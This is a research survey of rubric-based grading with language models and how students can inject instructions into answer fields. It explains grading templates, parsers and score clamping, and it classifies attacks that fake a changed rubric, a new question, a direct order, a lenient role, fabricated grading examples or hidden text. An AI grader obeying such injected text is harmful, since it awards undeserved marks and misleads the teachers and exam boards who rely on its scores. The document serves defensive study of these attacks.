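# Rubric-based grading with language models and its exposure to injected instructions

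## Automatic grading and prompt injection

Automatic grading uses software to score answers that students write in their own words. It includes automated essay scoring, for extended writing, and short-answer scoring, for brief replies that are judged mostly on content. Schools and exam boards want this software because marking by hand is slow and expensive, and markers tire, change their standards over time and disagree. In Estonia's upper secondary essay exam, two assessors mark each essay blind, and a gap of more than 30% between them triggers a third reading. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, report that 8.5% of the 7,672 candidates' essays needed a third reading in 2024, and that 60% of that year's 96 appeals ended in a higher score.

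### From counted words to written criteria

Page presented Project Essay Grade, one of the earliest automatic grading systems, in 1966. It predicted an essay's quality from surface statistics such as word frequency and length. Its scores correlated with those of human raters about as closely as the raters' scores correlated with each other, according to *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026). Later commercial products used the same approach with more features, which are properties of a text that a program can compute. IntelliMetric, from Vantage Learning, uses more than four hundred, as *PEMUTA* (2025) notes, and experts had to design such features by hand. Early short-answer systems similarly graded an answer by its length and the words it shared with a model solution.

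A long essay with unusual words can still be poorly argued. Karjus and colleagues describe the early essay scorers as consistent but weak at judging argument, evidence and reasoning. Students could also game them to a limited extent, by guessing that length counted and writing more. Such padding changes only a quantity that the program already counts, and cannot change the marking scheme.

*AutoSCORE* (2025) traces a shift, beginning around 2016, from hand-built features to neural networks that learn features directly from text. BERT, a language model from Google, then led to a standard method for grading short answers. As *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the model takes in the student's answer together with a sample solution and estimates how similar they are or whether one follows from the other. These models were trained on large sets of answers that people had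 already marked, and a new question often required new marking and training. A clever or odd answer could lead to a wrong grade, but the models did not follow instructions written in an answer.

Developers train large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and then train them further to follow instructions. A teacher can therefore write the grading criteria in ordinary words and give them to the model with the student's answer. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems*, consider this the main attraction of the approach, because the teacher doesn't need a large set of marked examples or frequent retraining.

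How well language models grade is still unsettled. On a benchmark of more than 16,000 answers from German science and mathematics lessons, Sun and colleagues found that language models given only a prompt generally did worse than models trained on marked answers. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, got better results on 631 German responses in economics and medical education. They tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models and replaced one human rater with the best performer. Agreement within the group of raters held steady or improved on 91 of 103 criteria. Choosing the best of so many configurations probably makes the method look better than it is, and Baumartz and colleagues say that schools would still need to validate the scores against human ratings.

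### The parts of a grader, and how researchers check it

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that defines what earns each score. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, each question has its own description of an incorrect, a partially correct and a correct answer. The Estonian rubric for year 9 essays has nine criteria, from argumentation to punctuation, each worth 0 to 3 points. A *reference answer* is a model solution that the teacher supplies for comparison. Students normally do not see it.

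The *grader* is the language model together with its prompt, the text the model receives as input. A school writes the prompt once, as a *grading template*, so that every student is treated the same. The template is a fixed text with fields for the question, the rubric, the reference answer and the student's answer. Only the last of these, the *answer field*, changes from one student to the next, and it is the only part of the template that the student controls.

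Researchers test whether a grader can replace a human marker by comparing its scores with those people have already given to the same answers. Accuracy is the share of answers to which the grader and the human give the same score. Cohen's kappa adjusts accuracy for the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This correction matters when most answers deserve the same mark. If nine answers in ten are correct, a grader that passes every answer has 90% accuracy but a kappa of 0.

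Many studies use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The human annotators in the study by Sun and colleagues reached weighted kappas between 0.65 and 0.86, depending on the subject and on whether they were scoring concepts or skills. That range is a fairer standard for a machine than perfect agreement. However, researchers usually calculate these figures on answers that students wrote in good faith. A grader that agrees closely with human markers on those answers may behave quite differently on an answer written to manipulate it.

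### One sequence of tokens

This is because a language model receives the filled-in grading template as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence contains the rubric, the reference answer and the student's answer. The model then produces its output one token at a time by predicting what comes next. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this sequence as the model's entire universe, with system instructions, messages, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning all arriving in a continuous stream.

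Chat models use special markers, called role tags, to label text as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own words or material fetched from outside. Developers train the models to give these roles different degrees of authority. A grading template can also put headings or delimiters around the student's answer. But all these markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and they work only because the model has learned in training that text after a certain marker should usually be assessed rather than obeyed. Nothing in the model's construction prevents it from obeying instructions in that text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary.

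*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models that were then state of the art. None had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Putting instructions in the developer's part of the prompt and data in the user's part, the obvious workaround, did not reliably separate them.

More recent work by Ye and colleagues suggests that models identify the role of a text by how it sounds. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained small classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal state. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect on that state. When applied to injected text, however, they picked out the role that the text imitated rather than the role on its tag. Sounding like a user therefore seems to affect the model's internal state in much the same way as carrying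 the user's tag. The experiments concerned chatbots and software agents, so they do not establish how a grader treats a passage in the answer field that sounds like a teacher. They do give a reason to expect that the field's label alone will not determine how the grader treats the passage.

Researchers disagree about whether this can be fixed. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it, and an ordinary model does this in the same way for instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in any model of this design that lacks an enforced separation between the two. The result might not apply to a different design. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes one in which the model rotates the vectors of data tokens, so that the same word has a different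 vector in a command than in a document. In the reported tests, such models separated instructions from data better than ordinary ones, even without special safety training, but this does not guarantee that they will resist every injection.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

*Prompt injection* is text that a model is given to process but treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It echoes SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database executes it. Web developers can prevent that attack by telling the database engine in advance which part of a query is data, so that the engine never runs that part as a command. David C argues that language models offer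 no such way to separate data from instructions, and that prompt injection may never have an equally strong remedy. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of software risks, adds that the text need not be visible to a human reader, as long as it reaches the model.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by the attacker's position. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user, for example someone who types messages to a chatbot to override its developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a document, email or web page that the system processes for someone else. This often harms the user, who may not notice.

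Instructions hidden in a student's answer are indirect prompt injection when a teacher or exam board operates the grader. David C gives a similar example, in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs against the requirements of a job and a candidate hides a line meant for the model in a CV. In grading, the student writes the text, while the teacher or exam board runs the model, gives it its instructions and relies on its output. *When AI Is Fooled* (Milani, Franzoni and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the student as the attacker and the unsuspecting teacher as the target. On a practice website where students submit their own work and read their own scores, the student is also the user, so the same text would count as direct injection.

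A system's *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can influence it, together with what the attacker can achieve at each. NIST includes training data, the supply chain of models, software, networks and storage. An exam candidate can normally reach none of these, only the answer field, where a successful attack could gain them marks.

A *threat model* states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and what they know. In Li and colleagues' threat model for grading, the attacker is a student who wants a higher score and adds text to their answer, leaving the original intact. The student submits once, cannot converse with the grader, and sees a final score without the reasoning behind it. They don't know the model, prompt or rubric. Because candidates also seldom know the questions in advance, the added text has to work unchanged on any question. Such text is called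 a *universal injection*.

Milani and colleagues assume a student with similarly limited technical skill, who needs only to cut and paste and change the colour of text in a word processor. They also argue that the more plausible the model's assessments become, the less an overworked teacher will check them, so the attack's chance of success depends partly on teachers, who have no part in it.

The conclusions we can draw from testing a grader depend on these assumptions. An attacker who has seen the rubric and can tailor the text to each question is much stronger than a candidate in an exam hall, and Li and colleagues fault an earlier study for assuming an attacker close to this. They also object that the study counted an attack as successful when the grader's accuracy fell. A student has no interest in making the grader less accurate in general, and would consider a wrongly lowered mark a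 failure.

Li and colleagues illustrate the attack by submitting the same wrong answer twice, first alone and then after a remark to the grader about the mark, unrelated to the subject of the question. In this example, the second version scores higher. A teacher would see a wrong answer with an impertinent line in front of it, but the language model processes that line as part of the same token sequence as the rubric.

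## Written criteria as the grader's instructions

A neural scorer trained on marked answers stores its marking standard in its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. It has no written criteria to edit, so changing the standard means retraining it.

A language model can grade answers without any change to its weights. It receives the rubric and the answer, assigns a probability to each possible score, and outputs the most likely one. Changing the rubric changes those probabilities, so a teacher can change the grading standard by editing a sentence. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) call the rubric the "primary supervision signal", although supervision in machine learning usually means labelled examples.

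A rubric that works for people may not work for a model. Experts write rubrics for colleagues who know the subject and are trained to mark it, and they leave much unsaid. A language model may apply the same criteria more strictly or more generously than the experts intended.

### How GradeOpt revises a guideline

Chu, Shomer and colleagues (2024), in *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*, present GradeOpt, a system that uses marked answers to improve the grader's instructions without changing the model itself. An expert supplies a guideline in three parts: the question stem (the full text of the question), the key concept (a description of the knowledge being tested) and the scoring rubric. GradeOpt then adds adaptation rules, which explain how to apply the rubric to kinds of answer that the grader has misjudged.

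For one question in their study, teachers look at a student's work on the lengths of shadows and describe what the student is likely to understand. The key concept is that an object's height is proportional to the length of its shadow. The rubric gives 0 points to a response that doesn't address this concept, 1 point for an accurate mention or implicit understanding, and 2 points for a clear and explicit analysis. It doesn't specify how detailed a mention must be, so an adaptation rule gives 1 point for any accurate mention, even without detailed analysis or evidence from the student's work.

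GradeOpt produces these rules with three prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The *grader* scores a batch of 64 answers and writes out its reasoning. GradeOpt compares the scores with those of human raters and passes the errors, eight at a time, to the *reflector*, which explains each error and proposes a rule to prevent it. The *refiner* then adds, deletes or rewrites adaptation rules based on these proposals. It does not change the expert's three parts, because Chu and colleagues worry that even a small change to them could distort the scoring.

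In one case, a teacher wrote that the proportions were equal because the measurements came from the same time of day and the same angle of the sun. The human raters gave this response 2 points, but the grader gave it 1 because it cited nothing from the student's work. The reflector proposed a rule giving such responses 2 points even without that evidence. The refiner's version included the whole response as an example, so a rule can stay very close to the answer that prompted it.

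A new rule may correct some scores but make others wrong, so GradeOpt tries several revisions in parallel, tests them on a separate set of marked answers and keeps the best four for the next round. To find difficult cases, it fills half of each new batch with answers similar to those the grader got wrong with the most confidence. It stops early if the results no longer improve.

Formally, GradeOpt looks for the guideline G* that maximises agreement with the human scores:

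G* = argmax_G (1/N) Σᵢ 1[F(G, xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is one of N marked answers, yᵢ is its human score, and F(G, xᵢ) is the grader's score under guideline G. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two scores match and 0 when they don't, so maximising the objective maximises accuracy. In practice, the search ranks candidate guidelines by Cohen's kappa, which worked better. The objective rewards wording that reproduces human scores on ordinary answers and doesn't account for answers written to manipulate the grader.

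### What the revisions achieve

Chu and colleagues tested GradeOpt on two collections. One contains teachers' responses to eight questions about teaching mathematics, with 229 to 265 responses per question and scores from 0 to 2. The other contains responses from 252 high school students in physical science, marked pass or fail on eleven items. The table below gives averages over the questions in each collection. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the marked answers. GradeOpt builds on APO, a general method for improving prompts.

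| Method | Teachers, accuracy | Teachers, kappa | Students, accuracy | Students, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on marked answers | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o with the expert's guideline | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o with APO | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o with GradeOpt | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

RoBERTa's accuracy is misleading because the model often gave every answer the most common score. On one teacher question, where 180 of 231 responses deserved a 0, RoBERTa was right 79% of the time with a kappa of 0, while GradeOpt was right 70% of the time with a kappa of 0.36. GradeOpt's improvement over the expert's guideline is large, but its improvement over APO is much less certain because each student item had only about 50 test answers. One answer changes accuracy by two percentage points, and the two methods differ by no more than that on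 ten of the eleven items.

A revised guideline can also fit one group of respondents too closely. When Chu and colleagues applied two of their guidelines to a larger national sample of new teachers, accuracy on one question fell from 0.92 to 0.70, only slightly above the 0.67 the expert's original guideline scored on the same sample. Revising the guideline again with 100 newly marked responses raised accuracy to 0.78. So the rubric has reduced the need for marked answers but hasn't removed it. GradeOpt used roughly 160 to 185 of them per question to revise each guideline, and more to choose between versions.

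Later work keeps the basic idea but changes the search. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds human feedback, partly to give people more control over the rubric. In *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026) argue that GradeOpt produces vague rules because it tries to correct unrelated errors together. Their system, CARO, sorts errors by type, such as answers worth 0 that received a 1, and writes separate rules for each type. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, average accuracy was 0.51 with the expert's rubric, 0.70 with GradeOpt and 0.78 with CARO. Some of the gain over GradeOpt doesn't reflect better grading. On one physics criterion, CARO raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.90, but its kappa was slightly below zero, meaning agreement was no better than chance.

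In *RubricWorld*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GradeOpt's benefit depends heavily on the task. With gpt-5-mini, it raised accuracy from 73.4% to 82.9% on one set of short answers. On essays scored from 1 to 6, it reached only 21.8%, compared with 18.2% for the original rubric and about 17% for random guessing. Their own system, which predicts the effect of an edit before testing it, reached 46.7% on the essays. These baselines may be unreliable. On another set, with four possible scores, the original rubric gave 7.8% accuracy, far worse than guessing, which suggests that something besides the rubric had gone wrong.

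Pu and colleagues also give an example in which the same edit raised accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6% on one version of a rubric and lowered it from 28.6% to 25.4% on another. A teacher who reads every rule in a revised rubric may still be unable to predict how the rules will work together.

### One overall score or a decision on each criterion

A rubric can require a single overall judgement, called holistic scoring, or a separate decision on each criterion. In the CARO study, the grader made eleven yes-or-no decisions about each physics answer. Its kappa ranged from 0.92 on one criterion to about zero on another, a difference that a single total would not have shown.

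*AutoSCORE* (AAAI-26 version) argues against the usual practice of putting the question, rubric and answer into one prompt and asking for a score. The model may overlook some criteria and overemphasise others, and a teacher can't easily check whether it applied the same standard to two similar answers. The claim about uneven emphasis comes from an earlier study, and the paper's experiments don't measure it directly.

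The proposed alternative divides grading between two calls to a model. The first extracts the parts of the answer relevant to the rubric and records them in a fixed format. For example, one science question asks which plastic stretched most and how to improve the experiment. The rubric gives full marks for a valid conclusion with two improvements, so the first call records whether the answer has a valid conclusion, copies out the improvements and counts them. The second call assigns the score from this record, the rubric and the original answer.

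The researchers compared this arrangement with a single prompt, using three models and four sets of answers. Weighted kappa improved in nine of the twelve combinations. The gains were most consistent on English answers and essays, where the rubrics have several components. GPT-4o's weighted kappa on essays rose from 0.25 to 0.34, although its accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.27. On biology answers, where the marker mainly counts key elements, the extra step lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, from 0.82 to 0.74, perhaps because mistakes in the extraction carried over into the score.

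This is evidence for collecting the relevant parts of an answer before scoring it. It doesn't show whether separate scores are better than an overall one, since both arrangements produce a single overall score. The second call still includes the student's original text, so dividing the work between calls doesn't by itself keep injected text away from the final decision.

### Fewer labels, better agreement

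The number of possible verdicts also affects a grader's reliability. Deng and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, on SciEntsBank, a collection of short science answers with three labelling schemes. With two labels, correct and incorrect, the model agreed with the human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. With five labels, agreement fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34.

Some decline in accuracy is inevitable, because five labels leave more ways to be wrong. The fall in kappa suggests that the task was also harder for the model. But the labels are correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant and non-domain, which aren't five steps on a scale. A grader that confuses a contradictory answer with an irrelevant one loses accuracy, even though most teachers would give both answers no marks. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well the model would award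 marks from 0 to 4.

The model was generally more lenient than the human markers. It often treated irrelevant answers as partially correct and frequently confused partially correct answers with correct ones. Where a rubric offers partial credit, such a grader may give marks to weak answers even when nobody has tried to deceive it.

### From misleading a scorer to instructing it

Students could deceive automatic scorers before those scorers used written instructions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GradingAttack*, review several such attacks. They credit Filighera and colleagues with showing, in 2020, that a disorganised answer full of relevant keywords could often earn a higher score. In 2024, Filighera and colleagues deceived scorers based on BERT and T5, two Google language models, by inserting adjectives and adverbs into incorrect answers. Human markers seldom noticed anything odd.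 Others tried random characters, shuffled words and machine-written text. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) includes tests that add sentences from Wikipedia to an essay, some related to the question and some not.

All these attacks exploit a statistical association between text features and high scores and, like padding, leave the marking standard unchanged. A trained scorer has no written instructions to override, so it treats even a sentence asking for full marks as more text to score.

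Language models haven't eliminated this older weakness. When Deng and colleagues altered students' answers, replacing words with synonyms reduced the grader's agreement with human markers the most. In the two failures they examined, though, the replacement had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so the grader may have had good reason to mark the answer down.

Written criteria add a different weakness, which is that students can imitate them. GradeOpt works because a language model will change its scores in response to a few extra sentences. An adaptation rule follows the expert's rubric and qualifies it, for instance by awarding a point despite a lack of detail. The rule is legitimate because the person running the grader put it in the guideline, but a student can write a sentence of the same form in the answer field. Both sentences are about how to award marks, and the model has to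 infer from their position and style which one has authority. If it gets this wrong, it marks the student's answer by a standard the student wrote.

One of the handwritten attacks that Li and colleagues tested poses as a change to the rubric. They also found that when attacks succeeded, the grader's written reasoning often referred to an updated instruction. This is consistent with the grader having accepted the student's text as part of its criteria, but does not prove it, since a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced the score.

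Research on language models that judge other models' output also shows how much a verdict can depend on a rubric's wording. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that attackers who could edit only the rubric reduced judges' accuracy by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that rephrasing a rubric can change a safety judge's verdicts even when nobody intends an attack. Students can't edit the real rubric, so these figures don't measure the risk in an exam, but they explain why a student would want the grader to mistake part of an answer for the rubric.

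### Whether a precise rubric leaves less room

A precise rubric should help only while the grader is still applying it. If a criterion requires two named improvements to an experiment, a sentence praising the answer supplies neither, whereas a criterion such as "shows good understanding" gives the grader much more freedom. But an injected instruction that replaces the rubric doesn't need to satisfy it, however precise the criteria are. A long list of conditional rules might even make an injected rule seem less out of place, although this is speculation.

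The closest evidence concerns general-purpose judges and answers that exploit a rubric through their content. *RubricArmor* (2026) supports writing precise criteria. It studies rubrics that language models write for training other models, and finds that poor responses can score well when criteria are missing or underspecified. Its method alternates between constructing such a response and revising the rubric to catch it. The revised rubrics beat the strongest competing method by 3.12 percentage points in average accuracy across nine sets of human or expert-style preference judgements.

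*PReMISE* (2026) found that operational rubrics, which state a checkable requirement, were more exposed to attack than abstract rubrics or very narrow ones tied to particular prompts. On VFR, the paper's measure of this exposure, operational rubrics scored 0.464, abstract ones 0.330 and narrow ones 0.297. The paper's explanation is that a checkable requirement gives the attacker a definite target. If a rubric requires claims based on evidence, for example, the attacker can add citations and technical vocabulary without providing any real support.

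According to the same explanation, an abstract criterion such as helpfulness accepts so many kinds of response that an attacker has trouble producing a clear violation, and a very narrow rubric applies too rarely to be worth attacking. The low scores may partly reflect how little these rubrics check, so they don't show that vague rubrics are safer.

Neither paper tests whether a precise rubric resists injected instructions, and a search found no published work that does. Li and colleagues used one rubric for each question, so their results can't isolate the effect of the rubric's wording. In the Estonian essay study, Karjus and colleagues found that injected text added an average of 6.43 points out of 27 when the prompt had no protection. Their detailed scale didn't prevent the attack, but they had no vaguer version to compare it with.

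A direct test would grade the same answers under a vague and a precise rubric, with and without the same injected text. It would also have to account for differences in the scores without the injected text, because a lenient grader using a vague rubric may already give a weak answer most of the marks, leaving little room for the injected text to raise the score.

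## How the student's answer enters the prompt

After a student uploads a submission, software turns it into text, pastes it into the grading template, sends the filled template to a language model, and records the number it finds in the reply as the student's score. Injected text has to survive each of these steps to change a mark. This report uses *answer insertion* to mean pasting a submission into the answer field and grading it without any dialogue with the student.

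### From upload to recorded score

The first step depends on what the student hands in. Text typed into a web form needs almost no conversion. A PDF needs a program that extracts its text, and a scanned page needs either software that transcribes handwriting or a model that accepts images. The grader marks the output of this step, which can differ from what a person sees on the page.

The software then fills in the template. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this step in a bioinformatics course. The system prompt, the part of the input set aside for the developer, contains general instructions and grading guidelines that stay the same for every exercise. The user prompt contains the material for one exercise: the question, the correct answer, the rubric, several submissions that teaching assistants have already graded, and the submission to be graded.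 The assistants prepare everything except that submission in advance. The software sends the model one query per answer.

Most graders ask the model for reasoning as well as a score, but the reasoning can influence the score only if it comes first. *SteadyEval* (Anghel, Craciun and colleagues, 2026) asks for a brief justification and then a final line with the score. GradeOpt's prompt, as Chu and colleagues print it, asks for the score first and then an explanation.

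Next, ordinary program code called a parser finds the score in the model's output. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* uses regular expressions (text search patterns), while Anghel and colleagues' parser reads the final score line. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) studied graders for programming assignments. They told the models to output only JSON, a standard data format, with one number for each of five rubric dimensions and no explanation. This output is easy to parse but leaves no reasoning for a person to check.

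Parsing can fail without any attack. Anghel and colleagues limit the model's output to 256 tokens, so a long justification could reach the limit before the model writes the score line. A grader may also quote the student's answer in its reasoning. If the quote contains something that looks like a score, a parser that takes the first match would record the student's number, even if the model had not accepted it. A parser that reads only the last line is less likely to make this mistake.

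The software then limits the score to the valid range. Anghel and colleagues clamp it, so a score below the minimum becomes the minimum and one above the maximum becomes the maximum. In their exams, the minimum is 1 and the maximum is the sum of the rubric's point weights, which is 10 for every question. They store each score with the full prompt and the model's raw output. A school that keeps only the score cannot later find out what text the model received.

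Some systems add further checks. In *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026) first check that the page contains an answer. Several graders then work independently, a supervisor stage combines their results, and fixed rules check the form of the final report. These steps should catch blank pages, isolated errors and malformed reports, but they don't by themselves remove injected text, because every grader still works from the same student page.

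### One answer through the template

Suppose a teacher asks a science class why a puddle disappears on a warm, dry day, and awards 0 to 3 points. The table shows a filled-in template for this invented question, with its parts in the order that Li and colleagues use in their study of universal injections. Bold marks the part that the student controls.

| Part of the template | Text | Who supplies it |
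|---|---|---|
| Task | Grade the answer using the rubric. Give your reasoning, then the score on the last line. | Operator |
| Question | A puddle disappears on a warm, dry day. Explain what happens to the water. | Teacher |
| **Student answer** | **The sun heats the puddle and the water turns into a gas.** | **Student** |
| Reference answer | The water evaporates. Its particles gain enough energy to leave the liquid, and the water vapour spreads through the air. | Teacher |
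| Rubric | One point for each idea: the water becomes a gas; particles gain enough energy to leave the liquid; the vapour spreads through the air. | Teacher |

The model receives the text of these rows as one passage, with short headings between them. It might award the first point because the answer says the water becomes a gas. It might withhold the second because the answer mentions heat without explaining what heat does to the particles, and the third because the answer doesn't say where the gas goes. The last line of the output would then give a score of 1. The parser would find the 1, the range check would accept it and the software would record it.

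Now suppose the student adds a sentence telling the grader how to mark the answer. The explanation of the puddle and the rest of the template stay the same. If the model follows the added sentence, the last line of its output gives a 3. The parser finds this number where it expects a score, and the range check accepts it because 3 is a valid mark. The student's recorded score is then the same as that of a student who explained evaporation fully.

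A range check tests whether a score is possible on a question, but not whether the answer deserves it. Reducing the number of possible scores doesn't solve this. GradeOpt's grader may output only 0, 1 or 2 for the teachers' responses, but an attacker only has to make it output a 2. On a pass-or-fail item, a false pass is one of the two valid outputs.

Clamping may even help the attacker. A candidate who doesn't know the scale could cause the grader to output 100 on the puddle question, and clamping would turn that into a 3, which is full marks. A program that rejected impossible scores would stop instead, and could send the answer to a person. Rejecting the score is also better when the grader malfunctions without an attack, since a grader that outputs 100 on a three-point question has probably not applied the rubric.

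### Where published graders put the answer

In the puddle example, the student's answer comes between the question and the reference answer, and the rubric comes last. Li and colleagues say it is common practice to place the answer in the middle of the prompt, and other published templates support this. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) puts the student's answer above the rubric and the correct answer. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studies language models as judges of other texts, the response comes before the reference answer and the rubric.

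GradeOpt reverses this order. Chu and colleagues define grading as placing the whole guideline before the student's answer. Their printed prompt has no visible answer field, so it is unclear whether the rules about output format come before or after the answer.

The *SteadyEval* paper describes its template in two incompatible ways. According to its overview of the experiments, the student's answer comes at the end of the prompt, with any injected text attached to it. A later section on the prompts places the answer before the scoring criteria and the list of misconceptions that should earn no credit. In that version, the injected text comes at the end, after the list.

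| Grader | Before the student's answer | After the student's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Task, question | Reference answer, rubric |
| GradeOpt (Chu and colleagues) | Task, question, key concept, rubric, adaptation rules | Nothing, in the formal definition |
| SteadyEval (Anghel and colleagues), overview | Task, question, reference answer, rubric, misconceptions | Nothing |
| SteadyEval, section on prompts | Task, question, reference answer | Rubric, misconceptions, then the injected text |

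The discrepancy affects how far SteadyEval's results apply to a real exam. If the second description is right, the injected text sits outside the answer field, where a student could not put it. Its final position might make it more effective than the same text inside the answer. However, three of the four kinds of injected text are labeled as a student's attack. A real student would be unlikely to add such a label, and it might make the grader less likely to comply.

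In *GradingAttack*, the earlier study of attacks on graders, Li and colleagues build a prompt from the question, the solution and the student's answer, then add their role-play text to the end of the whole prompt. This is the same as adding the text to the student's answer if the template ends with that answer, but if anything follows it, the experiment gives the attacker access that a student doesn't have.

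The order of the rubric and the answer could matter, but there are arguments for each order. In an ordinary language model, the internal representation of each token draws only on the tokens before it, so injected text can affect how the model represents the rubric only if the answer comes first. This favours GradeOpt's order, which puts the rubric first. But in that order the injected text is also among the last things the model processes before it writes a score, and no genuine criteria come after it to contradict a false claim about the marking.

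No published grading study appears to have tested this by moving only the answer. Li and colleagues varied the position of the protective instructions in their template but kept the answer in the same place. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a study of peer review, placed the same injected text at four different points in a scientific paper and also varied how often it was repeated. This tested where the injected text sits within the untrusted document, but not where the document sits relative to the instructions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* concerns the order of the score options within a rubric, which can bias a judge towards some scores. Comparing the published graders can't isolate the effect of the answer's position, because they also differ in their models, scoring scales and injected texts. For now, a buyer has no good reason to consider one order safer than another.

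### What the answer field can and cannot restrict

The template confines the student's text to the answer field but doesn't limit what the student can write there. A date field on a web form can reject anything that isn't a date, but an answer field has to accept free text. The student can write about the rubric, the reference answer or the grader, and can imitate the headings that separate the template's parts. If the student claims that the rubric has changed, the model has no separate copy of the real rubric to check the claim against.

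Rejecting every answer that contains a command would not work either, because some questions ask for instructions or criteria. In a Linux exam, the correct answers are commands. A student of computer security may have to explain prompt injection, and a trainee teacher may have to propose a marking scheme. The grader has to assess these answers without following the instructions or criteria in them.

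### What injected text imitates

Injected texts differ in which part of the template they imitate. The first five types in the table below each correspond to a short text that Li and colleagues wrote by hand. The sixth is an attack they adapted from research on long prompts.

| What the text imitates | What it does | Genuine text it competes with |
|---|---|---|
| A changed rubric | It claims that the standard for awarding marks has changed. | The teacher's rubric |
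| A changed reference answer | It claims that a different response now counts as correct. | The model solution |
| A different question | It replaces the question with one that the student can easily answer. | The question that the teacher set |
| A direct order | It tells the grader what mark to award. | The grading task |
| A new role for the grader | It asks the grader to act as someone who marks generously. | The template's description of the grader |
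| Fabricated grading examples | It presents invented past gradings in which poor answers received high marks. | Real graded examples, if the template has any |

All five handwritten texts work even if the attacker doesn't know the question. This is easy to see for a direct order, but less so for a changed reference answer, since the attacker doesn't know the correct answer. Li and colleagues therefore redefine the whole grading context instead of altering the real content. Their false question, for example, is unrelated to the subject of the exam.

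Unlike the other types, fabricated grading examples need not contain an instruction. Many legitimate graders include real examples to show the model how strictly to mark, as the bioinformatics course does with work graded by its teaching assistants. Injected examples work the same way. Li and colleagues combine 32 of them in one text, each with a question, an answer and a grading. In one, the answer is blank, but the accompanying explanation praises its technical knowledge. They argue that the number of examples matters more than the quality of any one.

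This makes the attack much longer than a single sentence. Li and colleagues chose 32 partly so the text would fit within the input limits of the smaller open models. An answer field with a strict length limit would leave less room for the attack, and a candidate would need to bring the text into the exam or have a way to paste it. The five shorter types would fit in almost any answer field.

The types overlap. The false rubric in *SteadyEval* also includes an order to disregard earlier instructions, so a rise in the score could come from the claim, the order or both. Anghel and colleagues' hidden variant contains the same demand as their direct order, but places it in an HTML comment, a note in a web page's code that a browser doesn't display. A student could hide any of the six types, so concealment is separate from imitation. Comparing the hidden variant with the direct order doesn't isolate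 the effect of concealment, because their wording also differs and only the direct order includes the label identifying it as an attack.

The six types also do not cover every attack. *The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 methods for attacking code graders. Some try to persuade the grader by appealing to social norms or a personal relationship. Others put the request in another language or a cipher, or try to constrain the form of the grader's output so that only a high score seems to fit. A persuasive appeal imitates no part of the template, and text that constrains the output comes closest to imitating the grader's own reply. The six types are still useful for testing a grader because they give at least one test for each part of the template that a student might try to replace.

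### Text that a human reader does not see

A teacher who reads a submission on screen may not see all the text that the model receives. A PDF can contain machine-readable text as well as instructions for drawing the page, and the two may differ. The machine-readable text has legitimate uses, such as searching a document or reading it aloud to a blind person. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) treats hidden prompt injection as a security problem in documents as well as in models, because the attacker first exploits the difference between the displayed page and the extracted text.

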